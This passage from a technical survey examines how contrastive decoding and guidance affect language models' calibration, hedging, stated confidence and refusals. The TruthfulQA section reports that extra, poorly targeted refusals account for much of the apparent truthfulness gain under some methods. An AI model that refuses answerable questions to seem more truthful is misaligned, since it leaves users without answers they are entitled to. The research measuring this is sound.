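| SocialIQA | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.26 | 6.67 | 7.08 | 7.15 |
| SQuAD with the passage | 2.36 | 2.25 | 2.45 | 2.38 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| SQuAD without it | 5.43 | 5.03 | 5.65 | 5.40 | 5.04 | 5.15 |

Contrastive decoding improved perplexity on all nine tests for Pythia, seven for OPT and two for Qwen. The largest gain was 0.31 nats, for Pythia on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose only from 65.8% to 67.1%. Most of that gain came from giving right answers more probability, with little change in which answer ranked first. Where Qwen's perplexity got worse, the change was small, at about 0.01 to 0.02 nats. Qwen's reference model was only eight times smaller than its target, compared with about a hundred times for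 Pythia, and Chang and colleagues suspect that this gap was too narrow.

These measurements are the best evidence for the view that a contrast can supply missing confidence, but they have weaknesses. Chang and colleagues chose the reference temperature T from five values separately for each test and reported the best result. They also left out every question whose right answer was not among the target's top 20 tokens. The target was most badly wrong on those questions, and the log score would penalise misplaced confidence most heavily there.

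The third weakness is that their version of the formula also flattens the probabilities, which alone would improve the perplexity of an overconfident target. The comparison doesn't include the target at its own best temperature, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reference model.

The OPT results are also evidence against the idea that contrastive decoding helps by predicting what a larger model would do. On CommonsenseQA, the real 13-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 9.31, slightly worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter target's 9.12. Contrastive decoding with the same target reached 7.23, so its improvement didn't follow the trend between those two models.

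The flattening also appears in generated text. Chang and colleagues used each method to generate eight continuations for each of thousands of prompts, then measured the share of two-word sequences that were unique. With the same sampling threshold, contrastive decoding raised Pythia's share from 29.7% to 48.6%. This version of contrastive decoding widened the range of outputs, whereas guidance narrowed it, as the two formulas would suggest.

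### How much of the effect comes from the mask

Studies of models that describe images separate the effect of the contrast from that of the plausibility mask. Bendre and colleagues asked three such models to describe 500 photographs and counted the descriptions that mentioned an object not in the photograph. They tested two contrasts at α = 1: visual contrastive decoding, with its noisy reference image, and self-introspective decoding, which gives the reference only the least informative parts of the image. They also sampled with the mask alone.

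| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding, with mask | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding, with mask | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Mask alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The mask alone did better than the mask combined with the contrast in five of the six comparisons, and greedy decoding did best on every model. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the difference between target and reference with random noise of about the same size, which lowered LLaVA's error rate under visual contrastive decoding from 57.2% to 51.4%.

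The mask works by making sampling resemble greedy decoding. At the usual fraction of 0.1, the masked replies shared more words with the greedy reply than with unmasked samples. The mask would therefore raise the agreement between repeated samples even without contrast, so comparing amplified, masked samples with ordinary ones can't show that amplification caused the extra agreement.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, confirm the effect by switching the mask on and off. With four contrastive methods, turning the mask on reduced mentions of absent objects in descriptions and improved scores on yes-or-no questions.

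### More "yes" answers

Chen and colleagues also show that accuracy on yes-or-no questions can hide a loss of reliability. Half of their test questions named an object in the picture, and half named one that wasn't there. Among the methods they tested, instruction contrastive decoding gives the reference a misleading instruction, and AvisC builds its contrast from how the model distributes its attention over the image. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

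| Method | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 90.2% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 88.1% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 89.8% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 91.5% |

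Visual contrastive decoding did not change accuracy, but it made the model answer "yes" more often, and those answers were correct less often. Bendre and colleagues found that the same method raised the log-odds of "Yes" by more than 3 on average for questions that LLaVA had already answered "Yes". If both effects occur together, "yes" answers become more confident and less reliable, so calibration clearly worsens while accuracy stays the same. AvisC improved both "yes" and "no" answers, so a contrast doesn't necessarily have these effects.

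### Measuring the contrast itself

Long descriptions make it hard to see how a contrast affects any particular word, because each word also affects the ones after it. Chen and colleagues compared two openings for a description, the second of which added detail but mentioned no further objects. The share of continuations that mentioned an absent object was 20.0% after the first opening and 31.7% after the second. All five contrastive methods the researchers tested made descriptions more detailed, so they could cause later errors without directly favouring any wrong object.

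Chen and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem by keeping the text fixed. It contains 2,000 photographs, each with five candidate objects, of which at least one is present. Some of the absent ones often appear in similar scenes, such as a fork beside a plate. For a right candidate and a wrong one, their *contrastive grounding margin* is

margin = difference d for the right candidate − difference d for the wrong candidate.

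Amplification adds α times this margin to the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one, so a positive margin helps, a negative one hurts, and a larger α magnifies either effect. Some of the methods tested consistently favoured the right candidates, while others made strong corrections that also introduced more errors. This helps explain why increasing the contrast improved some methods and made others worse.

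Comparing two candidates at the same position also fixes a weakness in Bendre and colleagues' analysis. They counted how often visual contrastive decoding raised the logits of the objects that LLaVA mentioned. It did so for 66.5% of the objects absent from the image and 61.1% of those present. But raising an object's logit doesn't raise its probability if all the other logits rise equally. Subtracting one candidate's logit from the other's cancels any shared rise.

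Even a positive average margin doesn't guarantee a better log score. With two candidates, if the target gives the right one a probability of p, a small α improves the log score on that question by about

α × (1 − p) × margin.

Questions that the target already answers correctly with near certainty have little effect on the change in log score, and questions that it gets badly wrong have the most. Suppose the margin is +1 on 90 questions where p is 0.99, and −0.2 on 10 questions where p is 0.10. The easy questions contribute 90 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.9 to the total, and the hard ones contribute 10 × 0.90 × (−0.2) = −1.8. Amplification would make the log score worse despite the average margin of 0.88, because the small gains on answers that are already nearly certain don't make up for the probability lost from the right answer where the target is already wrong.

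## Whether the distortion reaches what the assistant says about its own certainty

Most users judge an assistant's certainty from its words, such as "I think it's Olympia", "I'm 80% sure" or "I have no comment". Amplification makes these expressions, like any other tokens, more common if the target uses them more than the reference does, and rarer if the target uses them less.

### Fewer hedges or more

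Suppose the target opens its answer with a hedge, such as "I think", 30% of the time, and the reference does so 50% of the time. If a single token decides whether the answer opens with a hedge, the two-answer arithmetic applies. The odds of hedging are 0.43 to 1 for the target and 1 to 1 for the reference. At α = 1 they become 0.43 × (0.43 / 1), or 0.18 to 1, so the assistant hedges about 15% of the time. If instead the target hedges 50% of the time and the reference 30%, the odds become 1 × (1 / 0.43), or 2.33 to 1, and the assistant hedges 70% of the time.

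This calculation does not depend on the answer that follows the hedge. The two models could be equally accurate and differ only in the writing style they learned. Amplification could therefore remove half of an assistant's warnings, or add hedges to answers that are almost always right.

These figures assume sampling. Under greedy decoding, the program hedges on a given question either always or never, so amplification changes the result only if it moves the probability of hedging across 50%. At the usual fraction of 0.1, the plausibility mask also removes the hedge completely on any question where the target hedges less than about 9% of the time, even when the contrast favours hedging.

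Stated percentages behave in the same way. Suppose that after its answer the target writes "90%" with probability 0.60 and "70%" with probability 0.40, while the reference writes them with probabilities 0.40 and 0.60. At α = 1, the probability of "90%" rises to 0.77, and the average stated confidence rises from 82% to about 85%. If the target and reference are swapped, the average falls from 78% to about 75%. In either case, the probability of the answer itself could rise from 0.80 to 0.914, so an assistant can assign a higher probability to its answer while stating lower confidence in it.

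### What it means for words to be calibrated

A phrase that expresses uncertainty is calibrated when the answers containing it are right about as often as the phrase leads readers to expect. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, about 70% of the answers containing it should be right.

To measure this, researchers need to know how confident each phrase sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected confidence scores from human annotators for a large set of hedging expressions and built a small program that converts a hedge into a score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a language model to assign the scores, which are high for "almost certain" and low for "highly unlikely". With these scores, researchers can apply the usual calibration measures, such as expected calibration error (ECE),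 to words as well.

Calibration of this kind can miss much of the harm from amplification. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, half of them hard (right 60% of the time) and half easy (right 90% of the time). One model hedges on 50% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones. A more hesitant model hedges on 70% of the hard questions and 30% of the easy ones, so the overall rates are 30% and 50%, as before. The table shows the effect of α = 1 if the answers themselves stay the same.

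| | Answers with a hedge | Right, with a hedge | Right, without one | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less hesitant model | 300 | 65% | 79% | 145 |
| Amplified against the more hesitant one | 164 | 63% | 77% | 189 |
| More hesitant model | 500 | 69% | 81% | 95 |
| Amplified against the less hesitant one | 734 | 73% | 81% | 50 |

Amplification hardly changes how often hedged or unhedged answers are right. A reader who had learned to expect unhedged answers to be right 79% of the time would be off by only two percentage points. But in the second row, 189 of the 250 wrong answers are unhedged, up from 145. In the last row, only 50 wrong answers are unhedged, but 534 right answers are now hedged, so hedging does little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Resolution falls by about 30% in the second row and 60% in the last.

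### How closely words follow internal confidence

Losing hedges would do little harm if they carried no information about a model's confidence. Early evidence suggested that hedges often reflect habits of writing rather than confidence. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) inserted 50 expressions of certainty or doubt before GPT-3's answers to questions from four datasets. Accuracy averaged 47% after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. On trivia questions, GPT-3 was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

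They found a possible explanation in a popular training dataset. In its text from question-and-answer websites, expressions of doubt tended to appear in the answers and expressions of certainty in the questions. A model that imitates this text may write "I think" because answers often begin that way, whatever its confidence. The experiment also shows that a hedge can affect the answer that follows it, so amplification that removes an opening "I think" may change the answer as well as the tone. However, the researchers chose these expressions, so the results don't show when a model would hedge on its own.

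*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied hedges that models chose themselves. Liu and Cohan gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence, they sampled more responses to the same question and had a judge model check whether each response contradicted the sentence. They used the share that didn't as the measure of the model's internal confidence in the sentence. Averaging this over every sentence with a given hedge shows what confidence the hedge stands for in that model, even if people would read it differently.

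Within one dataset, a phrase's average internal confidence predicted that of new sentences fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. With averages from a different dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29; for GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same hedge can therefore stand for quite different levels of confidence in different subjects.

The ranking of the phrases by confidence looked more stable, but mostly because unhedged sentences had higher confidence than hedged ones. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings from different datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Most of the reliable information is therefore in whether the model hedges at all, which amplification can change directly.

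Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling models that they have good access to their own uncertainty. In earlier work, this had brought models' hedges closer to what human readers would expect. In their experiments, it made the phrases differ less in the confidence they stood for. Amplifying such a prompt with classifier-free guidance would probably produce more hedges, but these results give no reason to expect more informative ones.

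### Stated percentages and the spread of answers

The confidence percentages that models state are often badly calibrated, but part of the error comes from how they are scaled. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for internal confidence. This comparison favours internal confidence because the researchers had already recalibrated it. After isotonic regression, the ECE of stated confidence fell to between 0.005 and 0.032.

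The same study examined where in the network stated confidence comes from. A decoder could read it best from layers 37 to 40 and less well from later ones, which suggests that it comes from an intermediate assessment instead of the final logits. Amplifying the answer changes only the final logits, so a higher probability for the answer wouldn't automatically raise the stated percentage. However, amplification would also affect the percentage when the assistant wrote it.

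Training can greatly improve a model's stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave high confidence to right answers and to many wrong ones before calibration training. After training, it gave many of the wrong answers low confidence, and the log score of its stated confidence improved from 4.99 to 0.50. Always stating 50% would have scored 0.69.

Amplification could spoil this improvement by making the assistant express doubt too often. Suppose the trained model states low confidence for 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, while the untrained model does so for 10% and 5%. With the trained model as the target and the untrained one as the reference, α = 1 would raise these shares to about 95% and 54%, so the assistant would express doubt about more than half of its right answers.

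A model's answers can also be well calibrated even if the model can't state its confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* took 50 samples per question in more than 650 evaluations and found that base models were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. This held whether the models answered in one word or a full sentence, and even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. The paper's theory is that this calibration occurs when a model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide between meanings.

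To test the theory, the researchers trained a small add-on to make this prediction from the question alone. Qwen2.5 models whose add-ons predicted well were also better calibrated. The information needed for an honest statement of confidence may therefore be available before the answer begins. But the researchers didn't ask the models to state their confidence, and they trained the add-on to predict the spread of ordinary answers, not amplified ones.

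### What contrast does to refusals

None of the studies discussed here measured hedging or stated confidence both with and without amplification, so the effects described above are predictions. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that researchers have generally studied hedging, stated confidence and refusals separately. Of these three ways of expressing doubt, refusals have the most direct measurements under contrast.

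Many of these measurements come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models can decline to answer by saying "I have no comment". Chuang and colleagues tested three LLaMA models alone, in contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the reference, and with DoLa, which uses a model's own early layers instead. TruthfulQA counts refusals as truthful, so the right-hand columns below exclude them and show how many of the remaining answers were true.

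| Model | Refusals: alone | Contrastive | DoLa | True among answers given: alone | Contrastive | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 6.7% | 20.3% | 2.1% | 34% | 44% | 48% |
| LLaMA-33B | 38.1% | 62.7% | 8.2% | 39% | 50% | 53% |
| LLaMA-65B | 19.1% | 44.6% | 4.8% | 38% | 55% | 52% |

The results for contrastive decoding fit the prediction. LLaMA-7B refused only 2.9% of the time, less than any of the three targets, and contrasting with it made all of them refuse more. DoLa made them refuse less, which would also fit the prediction if the early layers favoured refusals more than the final layer did, but Chuang and colleagues didn't measure that. Both methods used the bare difference with a plausibility mask, and the experiments also penalised repetition, so the table doesn't show the effect of the standard formula at a particular α.

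A model that refuses less often can give more false answers even when a larger share of its answers are true. With DoLa, LLaMA-33B gave true answers more often when it answered, but it also answered many more questions, so the share of all questions it answered falsely rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. With contrastive decoding, that share fell from 37.5% to 18.5%, partly because the model refused most of the questions.

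DoLa's effect on refusals depends on the model. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) found that DoLa raised refusals from 6.0% to 30.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.5% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, but hardly changed them for Mistral-7B. *DeCoRe* (2024) found almost no change for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 43.9% to about 45%.

For Qwen2.5-14B, extra refusals explain nearly all of DoLa's apparent gain in truthfulness. The overall score rose from 69.0% to 82.75%, but the share of true answers among the questions the model still answered rose only from 60.0% to 62.1%. The extra refusals alone would have raised the overall score to 81.8%. They also seem poorly targeted, because if the model had mainly refused questions it would have got wrong, a much higher share of its remaining answers should have been true. *DeCoRe* cautions, however, that each method answers a different set of questions, so these shares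 are not strictly comparable.

### Contrast designed to abstain

Amplification can do little to bring out doubt if neither model tends to express it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, tested this with questions that a model could sometimes answer from memory, sometimes from a supplied document, and sometimes from neither. The model should have refused the unanswerable questions, which made up a quarter of the test.

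One of the methods they tested, context-aware decoding, uses the standard formula with the document only in the target's prompt. With it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never refused to answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model's F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions it refused, was 2.1 out of 100, compared with 2.2 without amplification.

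Their own method adds a third prompt, which tells the model to refuse if it doesn't have the answer. At each token, the program combines the logits from the three prompts:

combined logits = w₁ × question alone + w₂ × question with document + (1 − w₁ − w₂) × question with permission to refuse.

The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on how the entropy of each prediction compares with the entropy from a blank version of the same prompt. They are meant to be large when memory or the document provides useful information. If neither does, most of the weight goes to the third prompt. In one unanswerable example, the predictions with and without the document both favoured the wrong name "Andie", but combining them with the third prompt's prediction moved probability towards a refusal.

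This raised the F1 score for refusals to 55.5, compared with 52.1 for the third prompt alone. The two methods behave differently despite their similar scores. The published figures imply the following results per 100 questions, 25 of them unanswerable.

| | Right answers | Justified refusals | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with permission to refuse | 38 | 19 | 29 |
| Combination of three prompts | 52 | 15 | 15 |

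The combination refused fewer of the unanswerable questions, but also far fewer of the questions it could have answered. Removing the comparison with a blank prompt lowered the F1 score for answers from 72.1 to 59.4, and for refusals from 55.5 to 52.1.

Kim and colleagues' method preserves doubt by giving it a separate source, weighted according to uncertainty. As long as the weights stay between 0 and 1, the method blends the three predictions without extrapolating beyond them. It only chooses between answering and refusing, so even a perfect F1 score wouldn't show that the model's hedges or percentages were calibrated.

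### Contrast only where the model is unsure

*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide when to amplify, applying the standard formula only at tokens where the model is less confident than it has recently been. The reference is the same model, given a copy of its own reasoning with placeholders replacing the tokens it was most confident about. The placeholders make the reference's prediction more uncertain, and subtracting that prediction sharpens the target's.

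With the method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that the model attempted eight times each, rose from 73.75% to 78.75%. Tang and colleagues measure confidence by averaging the negative log-probabilities of the top few candidate tokens, so it is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability. The method intervenes at tokens where the model's confidence is low, and average confidence at those tokens rose from 6.36 to 6.67.

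With the method, average confidence over the whole text fell from 15.25 to 14.70 for wrong solutions and rose slightly, from 18.89 to 18.98, for right ones. Confidence therefore separated right from wrong solutions better than before. Part of the change may have come from the method correcting the easier mistakes, since the remaining ones would then mostly involve hard problems, on which the model was less confident anyway.

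The method also reduced the number of words marking explicit deliberation on the two AIME tests, but not on two other competitions. This is one of the few measurements of how the standard formula affects words related to doubt. However, such words in a model's reasoning differ from hedges in its final answer, and the study did not measure stated confidence or calibration.

*C3D* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses confidence to choose what to contrast. It splits the context into separate premises and contrasts the most confident prediction with the least confident one. If the least confident prediction is also the most likely to lead to a hedge, subtracting it would make hedges rarer, much as Lin and colleagues' audio models became less hesitant.

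A program could amplify the assistant's answer, then turn amplification off and ask the target alone how likely that answer is to be right. This would keep amplification from changing the stated percentage directly, but the target would still read the amplified answer, which might influence its estimate. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

### Honest about the model or right about the world

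A statement of confidence can misreport the model's own uncertainty, or it can accurately report uncertainty that is itself wrong. Liu and Cohan use the term *faithful calibration* for agreement between a model's words and its internal confidence, which is close to honesty.

Suppose a model has learned some common misconceptions. On each question about them, it gives the same answer in 95 of 100 samples and writes "I'm 95% sure", but only 60% of these answers are right. The statement matches the model's internal confidence but is badly calibrated. Writing "I'm 60% sure" would be calibrated but would misreport that confidence.

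Amplification can create this conflict in a model that didn't have it. If the target in the worked example is right 80% of the time, "I'm 80% sure" is both faithful and calibrated before amplification. At α = 1, "I'm 80% sure" is still calibrated but no longer matches the spread of the sampled answers. "I'm 91% sure" would match the spread but be overconfident.

Amplification also affects how researchers should measure faithfulness. If they estimate internal confidence by sampling from the amplified system, amplification can change the faithfulness score even when the hedges stay the same. If they sample from the target instead, the score shows whether the wording still matches the target's uncertainty. Researchers studying an amplified assistant therefore have to specify which system's confidence they mean.

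*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites Yona and colleagues' (2026) argument that people can trust a system with imperfect knowledge if it communicates its uncertainty honestly. If amplification inflated a model's confidence, reporting that confidence honestly would not be enough, because a reader who took "91%" at face value would still check too few answers.

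A developer can instead correct the words after the assistant has written them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several language models to estimate a distribution over how confident each hedging expression sounds. A language model then rewrites the answer to match expressions that suit a chosen level of confidence, without changing the answer's meaning. For an amplified assistant, the developer could choose expressions that suit a corrected confidence of 0.80 instead of the amplified 0.914.
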